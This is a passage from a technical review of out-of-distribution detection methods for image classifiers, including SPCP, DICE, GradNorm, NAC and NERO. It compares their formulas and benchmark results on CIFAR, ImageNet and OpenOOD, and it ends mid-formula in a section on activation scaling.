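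They compute q by finding the value that the top ρ percent of each image's contributions exceed, then averaging it over the batch. They set β = 0.999 and start with λ = 1,000, which is far too high to affect anything. The influence of this starting value shrinks by 0.1% per batch, falling from 1,000 to 1 after about 6,900 batches, or 18 of the 100 training epochs on CIFAR. This lets the network learn ordinary features before the cap becomes active. Fixing λ at its final value from the beginning worsened the near-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 31.67% to 35.19%.

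The cap is much stricter on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets. Xu and Yang set ρ, the share of contributions above the cap, to 30% for CIFAR-10, 0.5% for CIFAR-100 and 0.2% for ImageNet-200. In a ResNet-18 with 512 neurons, this puts roughly 1,536 of 5,120 contributions above the cap on CIFAR-10, but only about 205 of 102,400 on ImageNet-200. Xu and Yang suggest that a strict cap causes more conflict when there are many classes, because the classes then have to share neurons.

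They tested SPCP on OpenOOD with a ResNet-18. In this table of FPR95 values, the first three methods use an ordinarily trained network:

| Test | MSP | Energy | DICE | SPCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 48.17% | 61.34% | 70.04% | 31.67% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 31.72% | 41.69% | 51.76% | 20.54% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 54.80% | 55.62% | 57.95% | 55.21% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 58.70% | 56.59% | 56.25% | 50.59% |
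| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 54.82% | 60.24% | 61.88% | 59.77% |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 35.43% | 34.86% | 36.51% | 30.43% |

Of these four methods, SPCP has the lowest FPR95 in all three far-OOD tests. Its near-OOD results are much less consistent. SPCP halves the energy score's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by only half a point on ImageNet-200, where plain MSP does better than SPCP. The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large partly because the energy score does badly there, since SPCP's lead is 30 points over the energy score but 16.5 over MSP. Classification accuracy falls from 95.06% to 94.91% on CIFAR-10 and rises slightly on the other two datasets.

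SPCP also lowered FPR95 from 76.95% to 69.20% on Kinetics-Sound, a collection of audio recordings. It adds less than 5% to training time, but it has to be applied during training, so someone who has only a finished classifier can't use it.

Xu and Yang checked whether the cap could work without retraining. On CIFAR-100 they found:

| When the cap applies | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Accuracy |
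|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.62% | 56.59% | 77.25% |
| Testing only | 60.28% | 53.66% | 76.94% |
| Training only | 55.49% | 51.96% | 77.70% |
| Both | 55.21% | 50.59% | 77.70% |

Capping an ordinary network's contributions at test time makes near-OOD detection worse. Most of the far-OOD improvement comes from training with the cap, and keeping it at test time adds a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

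A cap alone may not be enough, as the four-neuron classifier shows. A cap of 6 lowers the score of (4, 0, 0, 0) from 8.0 to 6.0, but a typical class A image also scores 6.0, because it too gets nearly all its evidence from one weight. If training had instead spread that evidence over ten weights contributing 0.6 each, a cap of 1 would leave the class A image's logit at 6, while an OOD image with a large contribution from only one of those weights would get a logit of 1.

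The improvement on CIFAR-10 is less certain to come from spreading the evidence, because a cap on contributions also limits how large the logits can become. In the same comparison, T2FNorm, which normalises the feature vector during training, reached an FPR95 of 26.47% on near-OOD inputs and 12.75% on far-OOD inputs, both better than SPCP. Limiting the overall size of the features or logits may therefore provide much of the benefit, however the contributions are distributed. The two effects don't seem to be identical, though, because combining SPCP with LogitNorm, which normalises the logits, lowered far-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-200 from 26.11% to 21.95%.

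### Are dominant weights useful or harmful?

A detector can keep the weights with high average contributions and also remove unusually high contributions. DICE compares weights with one another, using their average contributions over familiar images. ITP compares one image's contribution through a weight with the usual contribution through that same weight. DICE's mask keeps the weight from neuron 1 to class A because it contributes 6 on a typical class A image, but a contribution of 8 through that weight can still be suspicious. In ITP's results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the mask and the test do much better together than separately, which suggests that they correct different errors.

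OPNP is harder to reconcile with DICE, because it deletes some weights for having a high average sensitivity. If the network is accurate and confident, the most sensitive weights connect each class to the neurons that are most active on its images. Many of these weights probably make large positive contributions, so DICE would keep them. Both methods improve on the energy score on ImageNet, so good detection must not require either keeping or deleting this small group of weights.

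Sun and Li's DICE takes advantage of the classifier's dependence on a few weights, while Xu and Yang blame that dependence for overconfidence and use SPCP to try to remove it through training. On OpenOOD, the evidence favours Xu and Yang. DICE is worse than the plain energy score in five of the six tests in the table above, while SPCP is better in all six. But DICE clearly helped the DenseNet-101 and ResNet-50 on the older suites, and SPCP has the advantage of retraining the network.

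The disagreement is also narrower than it appears, because DICE and SPCP mostly change different terms. Most of DICE's improvement on the older suites came from deleting the lowest tenth of contributions, which are almost certainly negative, and SPCP leaves negative contributions alone. Sun adds that contributions in the middle of DICE's ranking are small and vary little on both ID and OOD images, which explains why deleting them makes little difference. DICE can therefore work without concentrating the score on a few dominant weights.

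The two accounts imply different results for DICE on a network trained with SPCP. If DICE depends on the evidence being concentrated, it should help less once training has spread that evidence out. If it mainly removes harmful negative contributions, it should help about as much as before. Xu and Yang combined SPCP with several other detection methods, but not with DICE.

In *Pros and Cons of Weight Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Koda, Zolfit and colleagues (2023) tested pruned networks on image, text and tabular data. They found that weights with no use for classification are often useful for detecting OOD inputs, which is a reason for caution about deleting weights at either end of the range. However, pruning helped most with a detector that measures distances between hidden features. Deleting last-layer weights would not change those distances, so their finding may not carry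 over to DICE or OPNP.

*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2026)* describes a method that adjusts the dominant components of a weight matrix instead of deleting them, so components that contribute to overconfidence can still help with classification. These components are patterns across many weights rather than single entries. The method learns the size of the correction from the ordinary classification task. The correction worked best in the last layer, where DICE, OPNP, ITP and SPCP also act.

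## Comparing an input's whole contribution pattern with familiar patterns

In the four-neuron classifier, DICE, LINe and ITP all miss the OOD image with activations (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), whose contributions are unusual only in combination. Other methods score the pattern itself, without changing any weights or activations. Neuron Activation Coverage (NAC) checks how often each neuron's state occurs on familiar data, and NERO measures how far an image's pattern is from the typical pattern of each class. GradNorm, an older method, reduces a single image's last-layer gradient to one number and stores no patterns.

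### GradNorm: the size of one image's gradient

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the difference between equal probabilities for all C classes and the network's softmax output. Their GradNorm score is the sum of the absolute values of this divergence's gradients with respect to all last-layer weights. A higher score means a more familiar image.

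The divergence equals the energy score minus the average logit, plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to the logit f_c is therefore p_c − 1/C, and by the chain rule

∂KL/∂w_ic = h_i(x) (p_c(x) − 1/C).

Every entry is a neuron's activation times a number that depends only on the class, so the sum of absolute values splits into two factors:

S(x) = U × V, with U = Σ_i |h_i(x)| and V = Σ_c |p_c(x) − 1/C|.

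U is the total activation of the feature vector. V measures confidence, ranging from 0 when all classes are equally probable to 2(1 − 1/C) when one class has all the probability. The weights affect the score only through the probabilities. OPNP's sensitivities have almost the same form, but OPNP averages them over many images to choose weights, while GradNorm sums them over all weights to score one image. As with OPNP, the formula can be computed without backpropagation.

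Huang and colleagues tested both factors on the ImageNet suite with a ResNetv2-101. Average FPR95 was 71.00% for U alone, 73.18% for V alone and 54.70% for their product, compared with 71.03% for the energy score. U and V seem to produce errors on different inputs. Gradients from the last layer also worked much better than gradients from the last block of earlier layers (65.07%) or the whole network (69.35%).

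Multiplying by U helps only if familiar images produce more total activation than unfamiliar ones, which doesn't seem to be true on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured GradNorm's AUROC on that dataset as 54.90% for near-OOD images and 57.55% for far-OOD images, close to chance, while MSP reached 88.03% and 90.73%. On ImageNet, GradNorm beat MSP on far-OOD images (90.25% against 85.23%) but not on near-OOD images (72.96% against 76.02%).

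An experiment by Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggests why. They divided each feature vector by its length, which removes differences in overall activation. With ReAct as the detector, AUROC rose from 89.31% to 92.10% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 88.13% to 62.34% on ImageNet-200. GradNorm always uses the amount of activation, which therefore seems to help detection on ImageNet-200 but hurt it on CIFAR-10.

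### NAC: how familiar each neuron's state is

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, use the same KL gradient but keep a separate value for every neuron. For a neuron with output z_i, they define the state

ẑ_i = σ(α z_i ∂KL/∂z_i),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α controls its steepness.

For neurons that feed the last layer, the product inside the sigmoid can be written in terms of contributions:

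h_i ∂KL/∂h_i = Σ_c (p_c − 1/C) w_ic h_i.

If the network is fully confident in class k, this equals the neuron's contribution to k minus its average contribution to all classes. A neuron that raises every logit equally gets a value of zero, however active it is.

NAC then builds a histogram of each neuron's states over a set of training images, which gives an estimated density κ_i. The coverage of a new image's state is

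Φ_i = min(κ_i(ẑ_i), r) / r.

With r = 1, a state with a density of 0.4 has a coverage of 0.4, and any state with a density of 1 or more has full coverage. The detection score is the average coverage of the neurons in each layer, summed over the chosen layers. The idea comes from software testing, where code that tests rarely run is more likely to contain undiscovered bugs.

For ResNets, Liu, Tian and colleagues used the outputs of all four main stages. The last stage alone did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 85.84%. Adding the third stage reduced that to 44.92%, and using all four gave 40.14%. NAC can therefore use information that the last layer's inputs do not contain or do not show clearly. For the ResNets, 1,000 images were enough to build its histograms, an average of one per class on ImageNet.

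Including the gradient reduced FPR95 from 35.72% with histograms of the plain neuron outputs to 16.58% with the full state. This test used the last stage of an ImageNet network, with the iNaturalist plants as OOD data.

When NAC appeared, its average results were better than those of 21 earlier methods on three OpenOOD benchmarks. It lowered FPR95 from 24.27% for the best earlier method to 18.31% on CIFAR-10, and from 50.74% to 40.14% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, NAC's average AUROC with a ResNet-50 was 95.29%, slightly below the 95.74% of ASH, which reshapes activations. NAC came first overall because ASH's AUROC fell to about 52% on a vision transformer, where NAC's was 93.16%. All these test sets were far-OOD, and on one of them, the Places365 scenes, NAC did badly in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with an FPR95 of 73.57% compared with 55.30% for ReAct.

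The best reported results have since come from methods that rescale activations. *AdaSCALE* (2025) names one of them, SCALE, as the previous best for a ResNet-50 and reports better results across ten architectures from adjusting the scaling to each image. Guglielmo and Masana then obtained a lower FPR95 than AdaSCALE in six of eight settings, although AdaSCALE tended to have the better AUROC. None of these results is a direct comparison with NAC, and Park and colleagues omit both NAC and GradNorm from their main results table.

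Later work on NAC shows that an unfamiliar state does not necessarily mean an error is likely. In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted NAC to regression. Because regression networks predict a number rather than class probabilities, they replaced the KL divergence with the distance between the prediction and the average output. They tested the method on ten small tabular datasets, creating OOD inputs by shifting the data by about four standard deviations. On six of the ten, NAC's score had the strongest correlation with whether an input was OOD, ahead of an ensemble of ten networks and of Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random neurons switched off. They had tuned NAC on OOD inputs of the same artificial kind, which probably helped. On ordinary test data, however, NAC's score had the weakest correlation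 with the size of the prediction error on seven of the ten datasets.

### NERO: distance from each class's usual pattern

Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, compare neurons jointly. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that divides a network's output among its neurons, and apply it only to the last layer. The relevance of neuron j is

r_j(x) = Σ_c [w_jc h_j(x) / Σ_k w_kc h_k(x)] ŷ_c(x).

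The sum over k includes an extra "bias neuron", numbered 0, with activation 1 and weight b_c to class c. The fraction is therefore the neuron's share of the logit f_c. The term ŷ_c is the network's prediction for class c.

What this measures depends on ŷ_c, which the paper doesn't define precisely. If it is the logit, it cancels the denominator and leaves

r_j(x) = h_j(x) Σ_c w_jc and r_0(x) = Σ_c b_c.

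Relevance is then the neuron's activation multiplied by a fixed number, and the bias relevance is the same for every image. If one propagates only the predicted class's logit, as is common, relevance is the neuron's contribution to that class. If ŷ_c is a softmax probability, each contribution is weighted by p_c / f_c. Chhetri and colleagues report that the bias relevance differed between ID and OOD images, which rules out the first reading because it requires the bias relevance to be constant.

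They turn the relevances into a score as follows:

1. Collect the relevance vectors of all training images, leaving out the bias neuron.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these vectors vary most, and project them onto the first few.
3. Average the projected vectors within each class to get a centroid μ_c.
4. For a new image, find the distance D(x) from its projected relevance vector to the nearest centroid.

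The full score is

S(x) = (D(x) + λ |r_0(x)|) × F_k(x),

and here a higher score means a less familiar image. The constant λ is the average distance on the training data divided by the average absolute bias relevance, so both terms have the same average size. F_k(x) is the sum of the normalised activations, in absolute value, of the k neurons with the lowest relevance for this image. Chhetri and colleagues argue that the most relevant neurons respond mainly to features of the known classes, so signs of an unfamiliar object may appear in the others. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) follows a related idea by splitting activations into a decisive and an insignificant part. On the ImageNet suite, its combined method lowered average FPR95 by 6.87 points compared with the closest baseline.

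The four-neuron classifier shows what the distance adds. In the next table, relevance is the contribution to the predicted class, and the PCA, the bias term and F_k are omitted. The centroid of class A is then (6, 0, 0.2, 0.1).

| Activations | GradNorm (higher = familiar) | Distance to nearest centroid (lower = familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0.2, 0.2), class A | 3.40 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), OOD | 4.00 | 2.01 |
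| (1, 1, 3, 3), OOD | 0 | 5.18 |
| (3, 3, 0.2, 0.2), OOD | 0 | 3.00 |

The distance separates all three OOD images from the familiar one, which none of the masking methods did. In practice, familiar images are scattered around their centroid, so a distance of 2.01 may not be unusual. GradNorm detects the last two images because the network's prediction for them is an exact tie, but it scores (4, 0, 0, 0) as more familiar than the class A image. NAC could have trouble with the ties. When both classes have a probability of 1/2, the KL gradient is zero, so every neuron is in the same state as an inactive one. Neurons 1 and 2 are each inactive on half of the familiar images, so this state is well covered for them.

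### NERO's results and reviews

Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on images from inside the digestive tract. Kvasir-v2 has 1,000 images in each of eight classes. Three healthy landmarks (the pylorus, the Z-line and the cecum) were the ID classes, and the other five were OOD. GastroVision has 8,000 images in 27 classes of very different sizes, of which 11 normal and anatomical classes were ID. The networks were a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer called DeiT, both pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The table compares NERO with the best of ten other methods on each measure:

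| Network and data | FPR95, NERO | FPR95, best other | AUROC, NERO | AUROC, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | 28.84% | 35.44% (ODIN) | 90.76% | 91.77% (ODIN) |
| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 74.33% | 71.61% (NECO) | 75.95% | 79.81% (NECO) |
| DeiT, Kvasir-v2 | 18.96% | 21.86% (Mahalanobis) | 92.73% | 94.50% (Mahalanobis) |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 76.74% | 78.37% (ViM) | 82.03% | 76.95% (NECO) |

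NERO has the lowest FPR95 in three of the four tests but the highest AUROC in only one. On GastroVision, every method would accept more than 70% of the OOD images as familiar, far too many for clinical use. The Kvasir-v2 FPR95 threshold also depends on only 30 images, the least familiar-looking of the 600 ID test images.

The MICCAI 2025 conference published its reviews of the paper. The most substantial objection came from a reviewer who saw no clear reason for the bias neuron and no test of the method without it. Chhetri and colleagues replied that including the neuron consistently lowered FPR95 and left AUROC the same or slightly better. They promised to include these results, but the published paper does not contain them.

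If adding the bias term improved detection in such a test, that would not show that the bias relevance itself distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images. Even a bias relevance that was the same for every image would affect the score. It would add a constant to D(x) before the multiplication by F_k(x), reducing the influence of the distance relative to F_k(x).

Another reviewer asked for a better explanation of k. Chhetri and colleagues replied that values between 40% and 60% of the neurons worked well, and that they had reported the best one. If they picked the best value using the test results, as the reply suggests, the figures are somewhat optimistic, and NERO's leads of two or three points in FPR95 with DeiT are uncertain.

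A reviewer also asked why NERO outperformed the other methods more clearly with DeiT than with the ResNet. The reply was that ViM, Mahalanobis and NECO show similar gaps between the two networks. This is true of ViM and Mahalanobis, but NECO's AUROC was lower with DeiT on both datasets. The reviewers also pointed out that all the tests use endoscopy images, so the results may not hold for other medical images.

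### Is relevance better than plain activation?

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) used neuron-level relevance for OOD detection before NERO, although Chhetri and colleagues describe NERO as the first to do so. Its method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), computes relevance in the last convolutional layer and fits a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of each class. A mixture can represent several typical patterns for one class, such as flamingos in water and flamingos seen close up. An image is suspicious if its relevance vector has a low probability under the mixture for the predicted class.

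They also compared relevance with activation directly, on the task of telling images of one animal class from images of similar classes, such as different kinds of cat. Averaged over several layers, AUROC was 70.9% with relevance and 55.8% with average activations for a VGG-16, 78.8% and 60.8% for a ResNet-18, and 82.8% and 60.2% for an EfficientNet. Together with NAC's test of plain neuron outputs, this is good evidence that weighting activations by their effect on the output helps.

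The evidence is weaker for NERO. Its paper doesn't test the same score with activations instead of relevance, and the weighting may have less effect in the last layer than in the earlier layers that PCX and NAC also used.

PCX also doesn't beat simpler scores on every dataset. The energy score did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (an AUROC of 89.5% against 87.2%) and on 50 ImageNet classes (99.6% against 99.1%). PCX did better on networks that classify 200 bird species, averaging 98.0% against 87.4%. Much of that gap comes from the EfficientNet, where the energy score failed on two of the four test sets. On the other two networks, PCX averaged 98.5% and the energy score 95.7%.

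Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, compare gradients instead of relevances. They calculate the average gradient of the network's output for each class and find the main directions in which these averages differ. With g(x) for an image's gradient minus the overall average, and P for the projection onto those directions, the score is

s(x) = ‖P g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖.

A score near 1 means that the gradient lies almost entirely in the familiar directions. If GradPCA were applied to the largest logit and the last layer's weights, without subtracting the average, the gradient would be the image's feature vector, placed in the predicted class's column of the weight matrix. For a network that classifies its training data correctly, the score would then be the cosine of the angle between that feature vector and the class's average feature vector. By default, GradPCA uses the parameters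 of the last hidden layer, whose gradients also depend on the weights after that layer.

On a CIFAR-100 network pretrained on a large general dataset, GradPCA had an average FPR95 of 27.87%, compared with 28.30% for DICE and 58.41% for the energy score. A method that applies a form of PCA to activations did better, at 23.12%. GradPCA's main advantage was consistency, as it ranked in the top three in nearly all of the six settings.

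Seleznova and colleagues found that methods based on familiar regions of feature space work best with pretrained networks. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, a nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 32.77%, much better than the energy score. On a network trained only on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 69.66%, slightly worse than the energy score's 65.95%. Both networks in the NERO experiments were pretrained, so those results may overstate how well distance-based scoring works.

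### Storage, computation and blind spots

| Method | What it stores | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | One mask | A second pass through the last layer |
| GradNorm | Nothing | Two sums over activations and probabilities |
| NAC | A histogram for every neuron used | A backward pass to the earliest layer used, then one lookup per neuron |
| NERO | The PCA directions and one centroid per class | Last-layer relevances and one distance per class |
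| GradPCA | One gradient vector per class | A gradient and a projection |

None of these requirements is prohibitive. GradPCA processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second in Seleznova and colleagues' tests. Detectors that compare an image with individual training images need more computation, and Park and colleagues found the nearest-neighbour method slow both to prepare and to use. NERO avoids most of that computation by keeping only class averages. It is limited to the last layer because skip connections and attention make relevance harder to propagate further back.

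Comparing patterns can reveal when an input lacks contributions that a class normally has. Masking cannot reveal this because it only removes contributions that are present. NERO and PCX respond to deviations in either direction. NAC does too, but it evaluates each neuron separately and can overlook an unusual combination of ordinary states.

All of these methods fail when an unfamiliar image produces a familiar pattern. Dreyer and colleagues describe a blurry indoor scene that a VGG-16 labelled "Windsor tie". Many of the training images for that class have low resolution, so blur had become part of the class's usual pattern and PCX did not flag the scene as OOD. Seleznova and colleagues prove more generally that methods like GradPCA cannot detect any OOD input if familiar images span every available direction.

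The opposite error is to reject a familiar object because its pattern is rare. PCX flagged a correctly classified ostrich as an outlier because it stood behind a fence, and the fence had a large effect on the prediction. Distance from the usual pattern doesn't distinguish a new class from an unusual view of a known one.

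## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

The broadest comparison of contribution methods on a single network comes from Xu and Yang, who used a ResNet-50 on the older ImageNet suite. The columns named after OOD sets show FPR95:

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% | 86.17% |
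| ReAct | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| DICE | 25.63% | 35.15% | 46.49% | 31.72% | 34.75% | 90.77% |
| OPNP | 18.89% | 18.50% | 30.14% | 36.17% | 25.93% | 94.20% |
| ITP | 11.53% | 25.82% | 35.63% | 17.06% | 22.51% | 94.55% |
| DICE + ReAct | 18.64% | 25.45% | 36.86% | 28.07% | 27.25% | 93.40% |
| OPNP + ReAct | 14.72% | 19.73% | 30.23% | 27.78% | 23.12% | 94.98% |
| LINe (clips activations itself) | 12.26% | 19.48% | 28.52% | 22.54% | 20.70% | 95.03% |
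| ITP + ReAct | 9.78% | 22.82% | 30.87% | 18.09% | 20.39% | 95.13% |

Every method beats the energy score on all four OOD sets, but the order among the best ones is uncertain. ITP with ReAct has an average FPR95 only 0.31 points lower than LINe's, and the ranking changes with the test images. On the two scene collections, FPR95 averages about 24% for LINe and OPNP and 31% for ITP. On plants and textures, it averages 14% for ITP, 17% for LINe and 28% for OPNP.

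Many of these figures are copied from earlier papers. Xu and Yang took their baselines from the papers on LINe, OPNP and LAPS (another method that limits activations), and the DICE row matches Sun and Li's original results exactly. A number that appears in four papers may therefore come from one experiment. Researchers also chose settings differently. Xu and Yang picked ITP's settings using images of random noise, while Ahn and colleagues describe no separate validation images for LINe.

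Some of the copied results were similar when rerun. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reran several older methods with a ResNet-50 on the same suite and got an average FPR95 of 57.48% for energy, 30.77% for ReAct, 35.65% for DICE and 25.41% for DICE with ReAct, all within two points of the table. Its main comparison doesn't include LINe, OPNP or ITP.

### What contaminated test images do to the scores

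As Bitterwolf and colleagues found, many images in these OOD sets contain ImageNet objects. Let q be the share of such contaminated images in a test set, and let F_clean and F_cont be the shares of clean and contaminated images that a detector accepts. Then

FPR95 = (1 − q) F_clean + q F_cont.

If contaminated images scored like ordinary ID images, a detector would accept 95% of them (F_cont = 95%). An estimated 59.5% of Places images are contaminated, so even a detector that rejected every clean image would then have an FPR95 of about 57%. LINe's FPR95 is 28.52%, so it accepts fewer than half of the contaminated images, even if every Places image it accepts is contaminated. The calculation is rough because the estimate comes from the clear cases in a sample of 400 images, but the gap between 57% and 28.52% is large.

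AUROC on Textures leads to a similar conclusion. With q = 25.6%, ITP's AUROC of 96.03% is possible only if its AUROC on the contaminated images alone is at least 84%. ITP evidently tends to score these images as further out of distribution than ordinary ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the known object is small or only part of a pattern.

A detector can lower its FPR95 on Places by rejecting more images that contain known objects. This may partly explain LINe's five-point lead over ReAct on Places.

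### The OpenOOD protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 gives every method the same networks, test images and tuning rule. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare nearly 40 methods, with these OOD sets:

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

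For CIFAR, the near-OOD images show objects, like the ID images, while the far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so a detector can't separate them by image style. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories in the full ImageNet collection. NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand in response to the contamination.

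The benchmark also addresses problems in the older CIFAR suite. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. They left out the resized LSUN images because artefacts from the resizing make detection trivial.

OpenOOD trains each network three times for CIFAR and ImageNet-200 and reports the mean and standard deviation. For ImageNet, it uses a single downloaded ResNet-50, so those results have no measure of variation. It chooses each method's settings by AUROC on validation images, which include OOD images from classes that don't appear in the OOD test sets.

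Hassan and colleagues object to this design because the ImageNet benchmark excludes SUN, Places and four difficult texture categories (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled). This objection is weak, because ImageNet has classes for bubbles, honeycombs and spider webs, so part of the difficulty comes from contamination. Their stronger objection is that a real user may have no OOD images for tuning. OpenOOD's validation images for ImageNet even come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets.

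OpenOOD defines FPR95 differently. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. The two definitions can give very different values for the same detector. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses the older definition to test the energy score with a ResNet-50 on NINCO. It reports an AUROC of 79.69%, almost the same as OpenOOD's 79.70%, but an FPR95 of 77.58%, compared with OpenOOD's 60.59%.

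Xu and Yang compare both SPCP and ITP with FPR95 figures from the OpenOOD leaderboard. Their own OpenOOD figures presumably use the leaderboard's definition of FPR95. Figures that use this definition can be compared with one another, but not with FPR95 figures on the older suites, where the definition differs. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

### Which improvements survive

The next table shows AUROC on OpenOOD. The SCALE figures are leaderboard results that Xu and Yang cite, and the ITP figures are from their earlier paper. Dashes mark results that these comparisons don't include.

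| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 82.50% | 90.86% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 81.87% | 92.31% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| DICE | 78.34% | 84.23% | 81.78% | 90.80% | 73.07% | 90.95% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 82.38% | 93.90% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
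| SCALE | 82.55% | 86.39% | 84.84% | 93.98% | – | – |
| ITP | – | – | – | – | 77.38% | 94.17% |
| ITP + ReAct | – | – | – | – | 77.60% | 94.79% |

On CIFAR-10, DICE is 9 points below the energy score on near-OOD images and 7 points below on far-OOD images. These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points for either method. The two methods are almost level on ImageNet-200 and close on CIFAR-100, where DICE is 1.5 points lower on near-OOD images and 0.2 points higher on far-OOD images.

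On ImageNet, DICE improves only on far-OOD images, by 1.5 points, compared with 4.6 points on the older suite. (Xu and Yang print a far-OOD average of 90.25% for DICE, but their three individual results average 90.95%, which matches the figure from Zhang and colleagues.) ITP keeps more of its advantage, raising AUROC from 90.63% to 96.31% on the iNaturalist plants, from 88.70% to 94.51% on Textures and from 89.06% to 91.67% on OpenImage-O. On near-OOD images it improves by only 1.5 points and exactly matches ReAct, which needs neither weights nor class labels.

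Zhang and colleagues' results don't include LINe or OPNP, and Xu and Yang report ITP's OpenOOD results only for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is a reason to test LINe, OPNP and ITP on that dataset.

DICE, ReAct and ASH all do worse than energy on CIFAR-10. ReAct is slightly worse than energy, and ASH, the strongest post hoc method in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, is worse even than DICE. An explanation specific to contribution masks would therefore not fully account for these results.

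### Why DICE falls behind on CIFAR-10

The type of network can't fully explain why Sun and Li's CIFAR results, from a DenseNet-101, were positive and OpenOOD's, from a ResNet-18, were negative. Hassan and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18, on the six older OOD sets, and DICE's average AUROC was 94.69%, slightly above energy's 94.17%. Their DAVIS paper reports nearly the same result, but the same four researchers wrote both papers and some baseline figures are identical, so the two papers count as one replication.

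The choice of test images explains some of the difference. SVHN, Textures and Places365 appear in both suites. On these three sets, the DenseNet-101 results that Xu and Yang list average 90.69% for energy and 91.07% for DICE, a smaller gap than over all six sets. On Places365, DICE raises FPR95 from 39.40% to 48.59%. The older suite's other three sets make DICE look somewhat better, but DICE still has the higher average without them.

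GradNorm has no settings to tune, so it is useful for checking how the trained network affects results. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its AUROC is 93.49% in Hassan and colleagues' tests but only 57.55% on OpenOOD's far-OOD images. Different test sets can't explain the whole gap. On the three sets that both used, GradNorm must have averaged at least 87% in Hassan and colleagues' tests, even if it scored 100% on their other three sets. In OpenOOD, it could have averaged at most 77% on the shared sets, even if it scored 0% on MNIST, which only OpenOOD uses.

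The remaining possible explanations are differences in network training, code or image processing. OpenOOD's three training runs don't show which is right, because they vary the random seed but not the training recipe. For DICE itself, the same calculation is inconclusive, because the two results would be compatible if its AUROC on MNIST were below 69%.

The training recipes behind the published results differ. Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that decreased smoothly. Xu and Yang describe a DenseNet-101 trained with a weight decay of 0.0001 and three abrupt cuts in the learning rate. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it could change how contributions are distributed over the last layer. However, these comparisons don't vary weight decay separately, so it is only a conjecture that it causes DICE's poor result.

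There is better evidence that the pruning rate or the code matters, although it comes from ImageNet. The energy score has practically the same AUROC on three OOD sets in the OpenOOD and DAVIS tests, so the networks and images must be nearly equivalent. DICE's results nevertheless differ:

| OOD set | Energy, OpenOOD | Energy, DAVIS tests | DICE, OpenOOD | DICE, DAVIS tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
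| iNaturalist | 90.63% | 90.62% | 92.54% | 94.51% |
| SSB-hard | 72.08% | 72.08% | 70.13% | 72.83% |
| NINCO | 79.70% | 79.69% | 76.01% | 77.52% |

OpenOOD's version of DICE loses between 1.5 and 2.7 points, which may be due to the choice of validation images. DICE does worse than energy on OpenImage-O in both sets of tests, so tuning on its images could favour a pruning rate that works less well on the other datasets. If a similar loss occurs on CIFAR-10, it would explain only part of the seven-to-nine-point gap.

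Separating these causes would require training a ResNet-18 with both recipes and testing DICE at several pruning rates on both sets of images.

### Comparison with activation scaling

SCALE is one of the activation-scaling methods with the best recent results. For a given image, let s_1 be the sum of all activations in the feature vector and s_2 the sum of those above a chosen percentile. SCALE computes

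r = s_1 / s_2

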